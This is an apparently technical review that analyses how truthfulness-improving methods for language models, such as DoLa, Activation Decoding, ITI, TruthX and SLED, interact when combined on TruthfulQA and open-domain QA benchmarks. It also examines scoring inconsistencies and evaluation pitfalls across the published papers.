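In every case, the two methods together gain less than the sum of their separate gains. On average, DoLa alone adds 0.9 points, Activation Decoding alone adds 1.8, and the pair adds 1.6, so adding DoLa to Activation Decoding brings no further gain.

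Chen and colleagues state that the hybrid equals or beats the better of the two methods, and conclude that the two are complementary to some extent. The hybrid does so for the 7B model, by at most 0.2 points, but it scores below the better method on all three datasets at 13B and on two of the three at 70B. Across the whole table, it never scores below DoLa alone and usually scores slightly higher, but it rarely beats Activation Decoding alone.

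DoLa's reranking can easily undo a correction made by Activation Decoding. Suppose the final layer gives the true token a probability of 0.40 and a false one 0.42, and the entropy penalty favours the true token by 8%. Activation Decoding alone then chooses the true token, by 0.432 to 0.42. If the premature layer gives the true token 0.40 and the false one 0.30, DoLa's ratios of final to premature probability are 1.0 and 1.4. The 8% raises the true token's score only to 1.08, so the combination chooses the false token, as does DoLa alone, and the interaction on this question is −1. The paper doesn't describe how the hybrid joins the two methods, so this example assumes that it multiplies DoLa's ratio by the entropy penalty.

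The tuning may have contributed too. Chen and colleagues chose each method's settings separately for each benchmark, using one half of the data to pick the settings for the other. They don't mention tuning the two methods together. If validation could have switched DoLa off, the combination should seldom have scored far below Activation Decoding alone.

The choice of settings matters most for the smallest model. When the researchers chose settings on TruthfulQA and reused them on the other three datasets, Activation Decoding's gains on the 7B model shrank to 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3 points, smaller than DoLa's on all three. On the 13B and 70B models, the gains on TriviaQA and Natural Questions barely changed. The paper doesn't report results for the two methods combined with these reused settings.

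The individual differences are small, and the paper gives no error estimates for them. The timing test used a fifth of the Natural Questions validation set, so the full set has about 3,610 questions. If the scores cover the full set, the interaction of −2.4 amounts to 87 questions, and the combination answered 32 fewer correctly than Activation Decoding alone. The interactions near −0.6 are too small to rely on individually. It is more convincing that all nine are negative, but they aren't independent tests because they come from one model family answering the same three sets of questions.

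One of the nine also changed between versions of the paper. In the March 2024 version, Chen and colleagues reported an exact match of 21.0 on HotpotQA for the 7B model with either Activation Decoding or the hybrid. The interaction in that version is −0.8 instead of −0.6.

All nine interactions are also negative on F1, ranging from −0.7 to −3.7. The largest is for the 70B model on TriviaQA, where DoLa adds 3.9 points, Activation Decoding adds 4.8 and the pair adds 5.0. Exact match rises by only about one point in each case. The program seems to count any output that contains the reference answer as an exact match. If so, this pattern would mean that the methods mostly removed surplus words from answers that were already right. Two methods can't both remove the same words, so the overlap in F1 may reflect phrasing more than facts.

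### Truthful and informative answers

The pattern is the same for Truth*Info on TruthfulQA, with larger numbers:

| | Neither | DoLa | Activation Decoding | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 55.8 | 58.5 | 59.1 | 59.7 | −2.1 |
| 13B | 57.5 | 60.0 | 62.3 | 61.0 | −3.8 |
| 70B | 47.1 | 54.3 | 55.7 | 55.2 | −7.7 |

Again, the combination beats the better single method only at 7B. Only the 70B model's interaction is larger than the 4.8 points that Sun considers detectable when comparing just two methods. If DoLa and Activation Decoding had corrected that model's failures independently, the interaction would have been −1.2, so most of the shortfall needs another explanation.

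Part of that explanation is how often the model declines to answer. On the two larger models, the combined method's rate is closer to DoLa's than to Activation Decoding's. With Activation Decoding alone, the 13B model declined 5.5% of the questions. Adding DoLa raised that to 12.7%, close to the 13.0% with DoLa alone. On the 70B model, adding DoLa raised the rate from 15.7% to 20.9%, compared with 23.0% for DoLa alone. So DoLa undid much of the reduction in declined questions that Activation Decoding had achieved. A weak penalty applied to DoLa's much larger adjustments would have this effect.

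On the truth score alone, the interaction has the opposite sign:

| Truth score | Neither | DoLa | Activation Decoding | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 62.9 | 61.1 | 63.2 | 61.7 | +0.3 |
| 13B | 66.5 | 68.1 | 64.3 | 68.3 | +2.4 |
| 70B | 68.8 | 71.8 | 65.7 | 71.4 | +2.7 |

Activation Decoding alone lowers the larger models' truth scores because it makes them answer questions they would otherwise have declined, and they get some of these wrong. Combining it with DoLa avoids part of that loss because the models decline more often, so this table alone doesn't show that the methods help each other.

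Combining the two methods also makes the 70B model's answers more accurate than Activation Decoding alone. If every rejection counts as true, the model is right on 59.3% of the questions it attempts with Activation Decoding, 63.4% with DoLa and 63.8% with both. It gives false answers to 34.3% of all questions with Activation Decoding, 28.2% with DoLa and 28.6% with both. The combination would therefore suit a user who considers a false answer much worse than no answer better than Activation Decoding alone, despite the combination's slightly lower Truth*Info. DoLa alone would suit that user about equally well.

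### ITI's scores on the same datasets

Chen and colleagues ran ITI on the same questions but never combined it with DoLa or Activation Decoding. On the 7B model it was at least as good as their own method on two of the three datasets:

| LLaMA-2-7B-chat, exact match / F1 | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 44.4 / 44.3 | 19.6 / 20.1 | 21.8 / 20.4 |
| ITI | 46.5 / 46.5 | 19.7 / 19.7 | 23.5 / 21.5 |
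| Activation Decoding | 46.4 / 46.4 | 22.5 / 21.1 | 23.0 / 21.4 |
| Activation Decoding and DoLa | 46.5 / 46.5 | 22.7 / 21.0 | 23.0 / 21.5 |

ITI alone matches DoLa combined with Activation Decoding on TriviaQA and beats it by half a point of exact match on Natural Questions. The paper's claim that Activation Decoding outperforms all the baselines on these datasets is therefore wrong for the 7B model.

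At 13B, ITI appears to have no effect. All six of its scores match the unmodified model's to one decimal place: 63.0 and 60.9 on TriviaQA, 23.8 and 21.7 on HotpotQA, and 33.1 and 28.9 on Natural Questions. If ITI had changed even a modest number of answers, at least one of these averages would probably have changed. At 70B, three of the six scores differ from the unmodified model's by 0.1 and the other three are identical.

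Validation may have selected a setting with almost no effect. According to the paper, the researchers tuned the baselines by two-fold validation on each benchmark. If every noticeable steering strength made the 13B model worse, validation would select the weakest strength available. This would have to happen on both halves of all three datasets, which is possible if ITI harms the model on all of them.

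The paper's own figures raise doubts about this account. It reports a second set of results, supposedly with all settings chosen on TruthfulQA instead, and ITI's scores there are identical to those in the first set at every model size, including 7B, where ITI clearly changes the answers. Two separate tuning procedures could have chosen the same strength and heads every time, but a simpler explanation is that both tables use the same ITI runs. In that case the settings may have come from TruthfulQA, where ITI barely changed the 13B model's scores either. A program that failed to apply the steering vectors to the larger models would also leave their scores nearly unchanged. Knowing the chosen strength and how many answers changed in wording would distinguish between these explanations. Until then, the 13B and 70B rows aren't evidence that steering stops working in larger models.

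Zhang and colleagues also seem to have listed ITI's Natural Questions scores as DoLa's. Their DoLa scores for the 7B and 13B chat models match Chen and colleagues' on TriviaQA and HotpotQA. On Natural Questions, however, they report 23.5 and 21.5 at 7B and 33.1 and 28.9 at 13B, which are exactly ITI's scores in the earlier paper. The most likely cause is a copying error. Using 33.1 for DoLa on the 13B model would shrink the interaction term for Natural Questions from −2.4 to −0.9.

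The 7B model would be the natural choice for combining ITI with Activation Decoding. The two could interact, since Activation Decoding uses layers 24 to 32 of that model, and most of ITI's best heads in LLaMA-7B are in much earlier layers. Building the steering vectors into the model's weights would also change the activations at every prompt position, so Activation Decoding would compute its entropies from activations that steering had already altered.

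### A rerun that gives very different results

The multiple-choice results from the two papers conflict. In Chen and colleagues' results for LLaMA-2-7B-chat, adding DoLa to Activation Decoding leaves MC1 at 33.0 and MC3 at 25.2 and lowers MC2 by 0.1 points. Zhang and colleagues tested the same pair on the same model and found a sharp drop:

| LLaMA-2-7B-chat | MC1 | MC2 | MC3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 35.62 | 57.46 | 32.07 |
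| DoLa | 33.41 | 61.93 | 30.35 |
| SLED | 37.08 | 63.86 | 32.90 |
| Activation Decoding | 35.37 | 58.14 | 31.84 |
| Activation Decoding and DoLa | 33.41 | 50.31 | 23.15 |
| Activation Decoding and SLED | 36.23 | 63.15 | 32.23 |
| Interaction with DoLa | +0.25 | −12.30 | −6.97 |
| Interaction with SLED | −0.60 | −1.39 | −0.44 |

Adding DoLa to Activation Decoding lowers MC2 from 58.14 to 50.31 and MC3 from 31.84 to 23.15, whereas adding SLED, which adjusts the final logits instead of replacing them, raises both. However, SLED alone scores higher than SLED with Activation Decoding on MC1, MC2 and MC3. On the other three models that Zhang and colleagues tested, SLED alone also scores higher on MC1, by 0.25 to 0.86 points. The improvement over Activation Decoding therefore comes almost entirely from SLED.

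The drop with DoLa is more puzzling, because DoLa on its own raises MC2 on this model. Two methods that separately raise MC2 by 0.7 and 4.5 points would have to interfere very strongly to end up 7 points below the unmodified model when combined. Before accepting that explanation, we should check whether the program scored all the rows in the same way.

### What omitting the softmax does

When Chuang and colleagues left out DoLa's final softmax for TruthfulQA multiple choice, LLaMA-7B's MC2 rose from 52.2 to 63.8. They saw no such benefit on other datasets.

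Suppose the final layer gives a token a probability of 0.99, the premature layer gives it 0.30, and no other token passes the filter. With the softmax, the token's probability becomes 1, so it adds log 1 = 0 to the answer's score. Without the softmax, it adds log(0.99/0.30), or 1.19, only because the model became more confident of it in the later layers, even though it had no competitor. These additions accumulate over the length of the answer. They can change the order of the answers, which affects all three measures, and widen the gaps between their scores, which affects MC2 further.

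The omission makes no difference in greedy generation, because the softmax changes the scores at each step but not which one is highest. The omission therefore can't explain the interactions on open-domain questions or on Truth*Info.

Zhang and colleagues mostly left out the softmax in this test, even for the unmodified model, but they appear to have kept it for Activation Decoding combined with DoLa. The combination has the same MC1 as DoLa alone, 33.41, but its MC2 is 11.6 points lower and its MC3 is 7.2 points lower. Chuang and colleagues saw a similar effect when they restored the softmax to DoLa on the original LLaMA-7B. MC1 fell by 0.3 points, MC2 by 11.6 and MC3 by 3.9. The exact match on MC2 must be partly coincidence, since the models differ.

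Chen and colleagues' scores for the unmodified models are close to the conventional ones, which include the softmax, so the gap between the two papers' scores for these models roughly measures how much including the softmax matters. If the row for the combined methods included the softmax and the row for Activation Decoding alone didn't, the drop between those rows should be about as large as that gap.

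| | MC2: drop when DoLa is added | MC2: gap between the papers | MC3: drop when DoLa is added | MC3: gap between the papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 20.5 | 16.0 | 13.2 | 11.1 |
| LLaMA-2-7B-chat | 7.8 | 6.9 | 8.7 | 7.7 |
| LLaMA-2-13B-chat | 13.3 | 9.8 | 8.9 | 6.2 |

The gap accounts for 70 to 88% of the drop in each case, and it is largest on the model where the drop is largest. A scoring mismatch would therefore explain most of the result. This remains a hypothesis because neither paper describes how the program scored the combined methods, and confirming it would require the scoring code for that row.

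Some of the harm may be real even if the hypothesis is correct. On the 7B base model, adding DoLa lowers MC1 by 7.2 points, while the gap between the papers on that measure is 4.7. On the 13B base model, MC1 falls by 9.2 points. In their main multiple-choice comparison, Zhang and colleagues also let DoLa choose its premature layer from all the early layers, not just the half that worked best in validation. They argue that this wider choice makes DoLa perform worse, and it might also make DoLa less effective when combined with Activation Decoding.

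Another result in Chen and colleagues' paper shows how easily an unusual score can inflate MC2. When they ranked answers on the LLaMA-2-7B base model by the entropy penalty alone, ignoring the model's probabilities, MC1 fell from 28.5 to 27.1, but MC2 rose from 43.4 to 61.1 and MC3 from 20.7 to 32.9. Under the printed formula, every token's entropy lies within about 0.12 of log t. The usual TruthfulQA prompt is about 250 tokens long, so each token of an answer adds about 5.5 to the penalty, whichever token it is. Unless the program normalised the scores, this method would have ranked the answers almost entirely by length, with the shortest first, and MC2 would measure little more than how often the shortest answer is true.

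## TruthX and what has been combined with it

ITI adds the same vector to an activation regardless of the text. *TruthX* (Zhang, Yu and Feng, 2024) replaces that vector with a small trained network that computes a separate shift for each activation. This method raised MC1 on LLaMA-2-7B-chat by almost 20 points, far more than DoLa, SLED or ITI did on that model. Searches found no test of TruthX combined with DoLa, SLED or another contrastive decoder. The only combined experiment they found pairs TruthX with fine-tuning.

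### How TruthX computes its edits

The training data are TruthfulQA questions, each with one true and one false answer.

1. The program runs the language model on the question with each answer and records the output of every attention module and feed-forward network. It keeps only tokens that occur in both answers. For "People cannot learn in their sleep" and "People can learn languages in their sleep", these would include "learn" and "sleep". Each shared token gives a pair of activations for the same word, one from a true answer and one from a false one.
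2. An autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it, learns to represent these activations. Two encoders each reduce the 4,096 numbers of an activation x to 1,024. One produces a truthful code h_truth, the other a semantic code h_sem. A decoder rebuilds the activation as x′ = Dec(h_sem + Attn(h_sem, h_truth)), where Attn is an attention operation that lets the semantic code draw on the truthful one. Training penalises the squared difference between x and x′.
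3. A contrastive loss gives the two codes their different jobs. For a code s it is

   loss(s) = −log [ Σ_same e^(sim(s, s′)/0.1) / Σ_all e^(sim(s, s′)/0.1) ]

   where sim is cosine similarity. In the truthful space, "same" means every activation from answers of the same truthfulness, whatever the word. In the semantic space, it means the same word in the other answer, and the loss pushes different words apart.
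4. The program swaps the truthful codes within each pair and trains the decoder to turn the true answer's activation into the false one's, and the reverse.
5. The editing direction δ is the average truthful code of the true answers minus that of the false ones.

The contrastive loss falls sharply as a true code becomes more similar to other true codes than to false ones. When a true code is compared with one other true code and one false code, the loss is 0.69 if its similarity to both is 0.5. The loss drops to 0.0025 if its similarity is 0.8 to the other true code and 0.2 to the false one.

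When the model generates text, TruthX encodes each selected activation, moves its truthful code in both directions along δ, decodes both results, and adds the difference to the original activation:

Δ = Dec(h_sem + Attn(h_sem, h_truth + δ)) − Dec(h_sem + Attn(h_sem, h_truth − δ))

x̂ = x + αΔ

The semantic code is the same in both terms, so Δ should contain mostly what changes with truthfulness. Since δ is the difference between the average true and false codes, the two points being decoded are 2δ apart. If the decoder and the attention operation were linear, α = 1 would shift an activation by about twice the average difference between true and false answers, and α = 4.5 would shift it by about nine times that difference.

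A 32-layer model has 64 modules that TruthX could edit, one attention module and one feed-forward network per layer. For each module, TruthX measures on validation data how often an activation's truthful code is closer to the average for its own class than to the average for the other class. It then edits the ten modules with the highest accuracy. The best modules reach about 90%, and attention modules and feed-forward networks do about equally well. ITI changes only attention heads.

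Zhang, Yu and Feng used α = 1 for written answers and α = 4.5 for multiple choice, so the two sets of TruthfulQA scores come from models steered at very different strengths. They trained on half the questions and tested on the other half, then swapped the halves. The method needs little data. It scored 63.8 on Truth*Info with 30 training examples and 10 for validation, compared with 65.8 with 408 examples.

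Control tests in the TruthX paper show that the direction of the edit matters. Editing along δ raised MC1 on LLaMA-2-7B-chat from 34.6 to 54.2, while editing against it lowered MC1 to 15.5. Editing along random directions in the truthful space left MC1 at about 35, and without the contrastive losses TruthX had no effect. When asked what type of animal it was, the unmodified model answered that it was a human, while with TruthX it answered that it was a computer program, and with the direction reversed, a dragon. Some errors remained with TruthX, such as the explanation that veins look blue because oxygenated blood is blue.

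### Scores on TruthfulQA

The main comparison in the TruthX paper is with several contrastive decoders and activation-steering methods. One of the decoders, SH2 (Kai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), adds extra "hesitation" tokens to the prompt. Truth Forest, one of the steering methods, extends ITI. The last column is not in the original table.

| | Truth | Informativeness | Truth*Info | MC1 | MC2 | MC3 | Origin |
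|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 36.96 | 86.29 | 31.90 | 34.64 | 51.31 | 25.10 | Own run |
| Contrastive decoding | 55.30 | 80.29 | 44.40 | 24.40 | 41.00 | 19.00 | Copied, LLaMA-7B |
| DoLa | 42.10 | 98.30 | 41.38 | 32.20 | 63.80 | 32.10 | Copied, LLaMA-7B |
| SH2 | 64.38 | 65.59 | 42.23 | 33.90 | 57.07 | 29.79 | Copied, LLaMA-2-7B |
| ICD | – | – | – | 46.32 | 69.08 | 41.25 | Copied, LLaMA-2-7B-chat |
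| ITI | 41.74 | 77.72 | 32.44 | 34.64 | 51.55 | 25.32 | Replicated from public models and outputs |
| Truth Forest | 67.44 | 80.91 | 54.56 | 36.70 | – | – | Replicated from public models and outputs |
| TruthX | 72.95 | 89.72 | 65.45 | 54.22 | 73.90 | 44.37 | Own run |

The baseline is LLaMA-2-7B-chat, but several rows come from other models. DoLa's truth, informativeness and multiple-choice scores are the ones Chuang and colleagues published for the original LLaMA-7B, including the MC2 inflated by the missing softmax. DoLa therefore seems to lower MC1 by 2.4 points, although it raised MC1 by 6.6 points on LLaMA-7B. SH2's informativeness is its Truth*Info divided by its truth score, which is valid only if Kai and colleagues calculated Truth*Info by multiplying the truth and informativeness scores. In their tests, unmodified LLaMA-2-7B scored 40.76 on Truth*Info, so SH2 added only 1.5 points.

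TruthX still leads DoLa on MC1 when both use the same model. Zhang, Yu and Feng also tested TruthX on the original LLaMA-7B, where it raised MC1 from 28.3 to 49.0. Its lead is less certain on written answers. On LLaMA-7B, TruthX scored 43.7 on Truth*Info, about the same as the 43.5 that Li and colleagues reported for ITI and slightly above DoLa's 41.4, with all three scores calculated as products. TruthX's gain is much larger only because it started from a lower score, 17.4 rather than about 30.

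The same problem affects the chat model. The unmodified LLaMA-2-7B-chat gives true answers 37.0% of the time in this table and 62.9% in the results of Chen and colleagues. Its multiple-choice scores agree with theirs to within about a point, so the gap probably comes from how the two groups prompted the model or judged its answers. (The TruthX paper describes MC2 as a yes-or-no count, but this agreement suggests that its program computed the usual average.)

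More frequent refusals can't explain TruthX's higher truth score on this model. With TruthX, the model replied "I have no comment" to 87 of the 817 questions, compared with 187 with ITI. If the judge counted every refusal as true, the model was right on about 70% of the questions it attempted with TruthX and 24% with ITI. The unmodified model was right on about 27%, if its uninformative answers are counted as refusals. ITI's small gain in truth therefore came from refusing more questions, as it did on this model in Chen and colleagues' tests.

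Zhang, Yu and Feng say that TruthX doesn't share ITI's tendency to give uninformative answers, but their results for other models contradict this. On the base LLaMA-2-7B, truth rose from 24.6% to 79.1% while informativeness fell from 86.3% to 64.6%. On Baichuan2-7B-Chat, a Chinese model, truth rose from 47.9% to 93.4% while informativeness fell from 67.0% to 38.8%. Across all 13 models, TruthX raised Truth*Info by an average of about 21 points and MC1 by about 15.

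### Other factual datasets

Zhang, Yu and Feng applied the TruthfulQA-trained network to other datasets without retraining it. In all the tests, LLaMA-2-7B-chat chooses between given answers, so the scores below are not comparable with exact-match scores.

| | Unmodified | ITI | TruthX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 54.90 | 57.83 | 59.60 |
| TriviaQA | 66.75 | 65.95 | 66.79 |
| FACTOR news | 64.67 | 53.28 | 65.83 |
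| FACTOR expert | 64.83 | 51.69 | 65.25 |
| FACTOR wiki | 56.95 | 43.82 | 57.18 |

Outside TruthfulQA, TruthX adds 4.7 points on Natural Questions and at most 1.2 on the other benchmarks. These gains are much smaller than the 20 points on TruthfulQA, which suggests that much of what the network learned is specific to that benchmark. But TruthX does little harm on the other benchmarks, whereas ITI loses 11 to 13 points on the three FACTOR sets.

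### TruthX on a fine-tuned model

*Mitigating Large Language Model Hallucination with Faithful Finetuning*, by Hu, He and colleagues, reports all four conditions needed to calculate an interaction term. Its method, F2, trains the base LLaMA-2-7B model on the question-answering part of HaluEval, which has 10,000 examples built from HotpotQA. The model learns to answer a question directly, to recall the supporting fact from the question alone, and to answer the question when given that fact. Names and other important words in the fact count slightly more in the training loss. F2 uses LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed.

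Hu and colleagues then applied the published TruthX network for LLaMA-2-7B, with ten modules and α = 4.5. The interaction terms are calculated from their scores:

| LLaMA-2-7B | MC1 | MC2 | MC3 | FACTOR news | FACTOR wiki |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 24.60 | 37.76 | 19.43 | 72.20 | 58.65 |
| F2 | 24.48 | 38.62 | 20.18 | 74.90 | 61.06 |
| TruthX | 50.67 | 70.94 | 45.88 | 63.70 | 62.26 |
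| Both | 51.41 | 74.00 | 46.19 | 65.44 | 63.66 |
| Interaction | +0.86 | +2.20 | −0.44 | −0.96 | −1.01 |

TruthX accounts for nearly all of the joint improvement on TruthfulQA. On MC1, F2 alone gets one fewer question right than the unmodified model, and adding it to TruthX gains six. The MC2 interaction of +2.20 is the largest in the table, but the choice of checkpoint probably inflated it. Hu and colleagues evaluated the model every 10 steps during fine-tuning, and the "both" row is identical to the checkpoint that scored highest on MC2 with TruthX applied. Six passes through 10,000 examples in batches of 128 would give about 47 checkpoints, and the choice among them used the test questions. TruthX alone had no such advantage. With the checkpoint that scored highest on MC1, the MC2 interaction would be +1.35, assuming the same score for F2 alone.

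The baseline is also doubtful. Hu and colleagues' unmodified LLaMA-2-7B scores 24.6 on MC1, while Zhang, Yu and Feng report 31.8 for the same model and Kai and colleagues report 28.4. Yet with TruthX added, Hu and colleagues' model scores slightly higher than the one in the original TruthX paper. The prompt Hu and colleagues print omits TruthfulQA's usual instruction to avoid common myths, and they loaded the model at 8-bit precision. Perhaps only the TruthX runs used the official code's prompt, in which case TruthX's 26-point gain on MC1 would partly reflect the prompt. The interaction term would be less affected, because it compares F2's effect with and without TruthX, and each effect would be measured with the same prompt throughout.

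On news text, TruthX lowers accuracy by 8.5 points, a loss that didn't appear when Zhang, Yu and Feng tested the chat model. Hu and colleagues suggest that TruthX overfits to TruthfulQA. Adding F2 recovers 1.7 points, but the combination still scores 6.8 points below the unmodified model and 9.5 below F2 alone, so it would be better to switch TruthX off for news text. On Wikipedia text, both methods help, and their gains overlap slightly. The unmodified model's two FACTOR scores are identical to Kai and colleagues', but its TruthfulQA scores aren't. If Hu and colleagues copied the FACTOR scores, differences in set-up could account for part of each apparent change on FACTOR.

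The TruthX network still worked on the fine-tuned model, even though it was trained on the original model's activations. This is consistent with the transfer tests in the TruthX paper. A network trained on base LLaMA-2-7B raised the chat version's MC1 by 11.0 points, compared with 19.6 for one trained on the chat model itself. However, a network trained on the first-generation LLaMA-7B lowered LLaMA-2-7B's score by 9.3 points.

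Hu and colleagues call F2 "orthogonal" to methods such as TruthX. Their results support the modest claim that TruthX still works after light fine-tuning. They don't show whether adding a layer contrast to TruthX would help, since F2 changes the model's weights without changing the decoding rule.

### What a test with a layer contrast would measure

Papers have mostly either compared contrastive decoding and TruthX as alternatives or not included both. *LayerCake* (2025), a newer layer-contrastive method, lists greedy decoding, DoLa and SLED as its baselines, but not TruthX. In the SLED abstract, Zhang and colleagues claim that their method combines flexibly with other decoding methods, but TruthX is not one. Zhang, Yu and Feng, who introduced TruthX, suggest pairing it with external knowledge sources, because it can't supply facts that the model never learned.

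The main question in combining TruthX with DoLa is how much of TruthX's shift is already present in the premature layer, because DoLa's subtraction would cancel that part. Zhang, Yu and Feng found the highest probing accuracy in layers 10 to 20, and editing a single module there also gave the largest gains in MC1. On a 32-layer model, DoLa chooses its premature layer for TruthfulQA from layers 16 to 30. Most of the editing has therefore probably happened by the time DoLa takes its early prediction, although the paper doesn't list the ten selected modules. TruthX changes the whole output of each module, including feed-forward networks, which ITI doesn't edit, so there may be more for DoLa to cancel than with ITI. Measuring how much of the shift survives the subtraction, as suggested earlier for ITI, would settle this.

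SLED, which keeps the steered final logits, is less exposed to this problem. It also gave the unexpectedly large MC1 gain with ITI. TruthX alone scores 54.2 on MC1, well above the 43.3 for ITI and SLED together, though the scoring methods differ between the two papers. Running SLED on TruthX would show whether SLED's large gain depends on something particular to the ITI model.

TruthX leaves fewer errors for a decoder to correct. LLaMA-2-7B-chat gets 534 of the 817 questions wrong on MC1, and TruthX reduces this to 374. A decoder that corrected a tenth of the errors in either model, without causing new ones, would add 6.5 points to the unmodified model and 4.6 to the steered one. The interaction would be −2.0 even though the decoder corrected the same share of errors in both. The gain on the steered model would fall just short of the 4.8 points that Sun considers reliably detectable, so TruthfulQA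 may have too few questions to detect it.

A weaker edit would leave more room for layer-contrastive decoding to improve the score. With ten modules and α = 0.1, TruthX scored 51.7 on Truth*Info, a gain 59% as large as the one at α = 1. If decoding could supply the rest, it might avoid some of the damage that strong editing can do on other text. The combination would also be worth testing on the base LLaMA-2-7B, because TruthX makes that model's answers much less informative and DoLa has usually made models more likely to answer.

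The software for such a test is available. ICTNLP's *TruthX* repository includes trained networks for all 13 models and a version of LLaMA-2-7B-chat with TruthX built in. The built-in version would be the easiest to run with another decoder but, like the downloadable ITI models, it was probably trained on some of the test questions. The official evaluation avoids this by using two networks and testing each question with the one that wasn't trained on it.

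## Whether the separate gains survive on newer instruction-tuned models

Nearly all the combined results so far come from LLaMA-2 models released in 2023. A combination is less promising on a newer model if DoLa, SLED or ITI no longer helps that model on its own, and published results on whether these methods still help are mixed. DoLa raises scores on some recent models and lowers them on others, while the most careful recent test of ITI is too small to show either benefit or harm.

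### Sun's controlled study

DoLa and ITI first showed gains on models that answered perhaps a quarter to a third of TruthfulQA questions correctly. Llama-3-8B-Instruct answers about 61% of the questions both truthfully and informatively, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct about 76%. Sun compared 15 such methods, though not every method on every model, to see how much they still add at that level. The learned methods were trained on 512 examples from HaluEval to keep TruthfulQA questions out of training. Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-235B served as judges.

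The main comparison used 100 TruthfulQA questions and Llama-3-8B-Instruct:

| | Truth | Informativeness | Both true and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 66 | 69 | 59 |
| Sampling at temperature 0.3 | – | – | 61 |
| DoLa, best of seven settings | 65 | 67 | 58 |
| Contrastive decoding | 93 | 61 | 57 |
| ITI, best of three strengths | 68 | 65 | 56 |
| TRACE-LD | 68 | 72 | 60 |
| HiddenSteer | 58 | 60 | 53 |
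| LoRA | 59 | 57 | 49 |
| Self-critique | 75 | 83 | 71 |

Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses tokens, and at 0.3 it still strongly favours the most probable ones. TRACE-LD is a small trained network that adjusts the logits. In self-critique, the model writes an answer, then criticises and revises it.

Sun ran ITI but may have tested only weak steering, with strengths of 0.5, 1 and 5, whereas Li and colleagues used 15 on LLaMA-7B. The two scales may not match, because Sun wrote a new implementation and doesn't give the number of heads or the source of the directions. HiddenSteer's name suggests that it also changes hidden states, but the paper doesn't describe how it works.

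The version of DoLa tested was also a reimplementation, because the official code doesn't support Llama-3's attention design. Its seven settings included single fixed layers (8, 16 and 24) and dynamic choices from early, middle or late layers. All seven scored between 58% and 60% according to the paper's text, but its table lists 58% as the best score. The sweep may have used a second sample of 200 questions, on which greedy decoding scored 61%. Either way, no setting beat greedy decoding.

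### What 100 questions can show

A score of 59% on 100 questions has a standard error of √(0.59 × 0.41/100), or 4.9 percentage points. Comparing two methods on the same questions is somewhat more precise, because only the questions on which their verdicts differ add noise. Sun reports those counts for TRACE-LD on all 817 questions: it won 72 and lost 88, so the verdict changed on about 20%. If DoLa and ITI change verdicts as often, a difference measured on 100 questions has a standard error of about 4.4 points. The 95% interval for DoLa's effect then runs from about −10 to +8 points, and for ITI's from −12 to +6. (The table in the paper prints ITI's change as −2, but 56 minus 59 is −3.)

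These intervals include both gains large enough to matter in practice and substantial harm. But they make it unlikely that DoLa, at least in this implementation, still adds the 12 to 14 points it added to LLaMA-7B.

Self-critique's gain fell from 12 points on the 100 questions to 3.1 on the full benchmark, and TRACE-LD's 1-point gain became a 2-point loss. Sun concludes that no token-level method significantly improves the full-benchmark score, but the full-benchmark table includes neither DoLa nor ITI.

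Sun reports the 4.8-point detection limit used in earlier sections for the full benchmark in one place and for 200 questions in another. The win and loss counts fit the full benchmark, where an effect needs to be about 4 to 5 points to have an 80% chance of detection. With 200 questions, it would need to be about 9 points.

### Five ways the score can move

Sun traces five influences on the measured gains, mostly using TRACE-LD:

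- **Training overlap.** Sun's claim that overlap with TruthfulQA inflates gains sixfold rests on the first of the two experiments described earlier. In the second, more overlap gave lower scores: the change from greedy decoding was +1.5 points after HaluEval training, zero at 5% overlap and −1.5 at 27%.
- **The judge.** A more detailed prompt for the same judge raised greedy decoding from 59% to 83% and turned TRACE-LD's 1-point gain into a 3-point loss. The 21-point loss mentioned earlier came from Qwen-235B.
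- **Missing baselines.** Sampling at temperature 0.3 beat TRACE-LD by a point without any training.
- **Length and refusals.** TRACE-LD's 1-point advantage halved on answers of matched length and became a 2.2-point deficit on answers that weren't refusals.
- **Noise.** Changing the random seed moved scores by about 1.3 points, as much as many of the differences in the main table.

Truth and informativeness need separate reporting because a method can raise one while lowering the other. When Sun increased the strength of contrastive decoding from 0.1 to 2, truth rose from 84% to 93%, but informativeness fell from 76% to 42%. The share of answers that were both true and informative fell from 66% to 40%. The weakest setting may be an exception to the finding that these methods don't help, since its 66% is higher than the 59 to 61% that greedy decoding scores elsewhere in the study. However,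 Sun doesn't give a matching greedy score for that sweep.

To see why token-level changes failed, Sun examined 2,946 tokens generated with TRACE-LD. The network changed the chosen token at 15.3% of positions, spread evenly through the answers, and 53% of the changes fell on function words such as "the" or "of". A gate meant to switch the adjustment on only for risky tokens stayed almost fully open. Sun also tried 43 training configurations, whose truthfulness scores differed by at most 4 points. These findings explain TRACE-LD's behaviour but not DoLa's or ITI's, which work by different rules.

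The tests on other benchmarks also leave out DoLa and ITI. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, TRACE-LD lost 5.8 points on HaluEval, the dataset it had trained on, and 1.4 on TriviaQA. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it gained 3.9 points on TruthfulQA and lost less than a point on each of HaluEval and TriviaQA. Asking the Llama model to reason before answering worked much better, adding 12.0 points on TruthfulQA, 19.4 on HaluEval and 5.6 on TriviaQA. Longer answers don't explain the TruthfulQA gain, because the model scored 75% when limited to one or two sentences, with answers less than half as long as those from greedy decoding. Any combination of steering and layer contrast on this model therefore needs to be compared with a simple change of prompt.

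### DoLa on other model families

Sun suggests that instruction tuning may already have captured most of what these methods once added. But DoLa's gains also disappear on models that seem to have had no such tuning. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tested it on ten models from seven families, all apparently base versions. They tried four ranges of candidate layers and six thresholds for the plausibility filter, and kept the combination with the best MC1. The scores below include the final softmax:

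| MC1 | Unmodified | DoLa |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 26 | 32 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 23 | 26 |
| OLMo 7B | 25 | 25 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 29 | 29 |
| Mistral 7B | 32 | 32 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 32 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 39 | 37 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 37 | 34 |
| Llama 3 70B | 35 | 35 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 44 | 39 |

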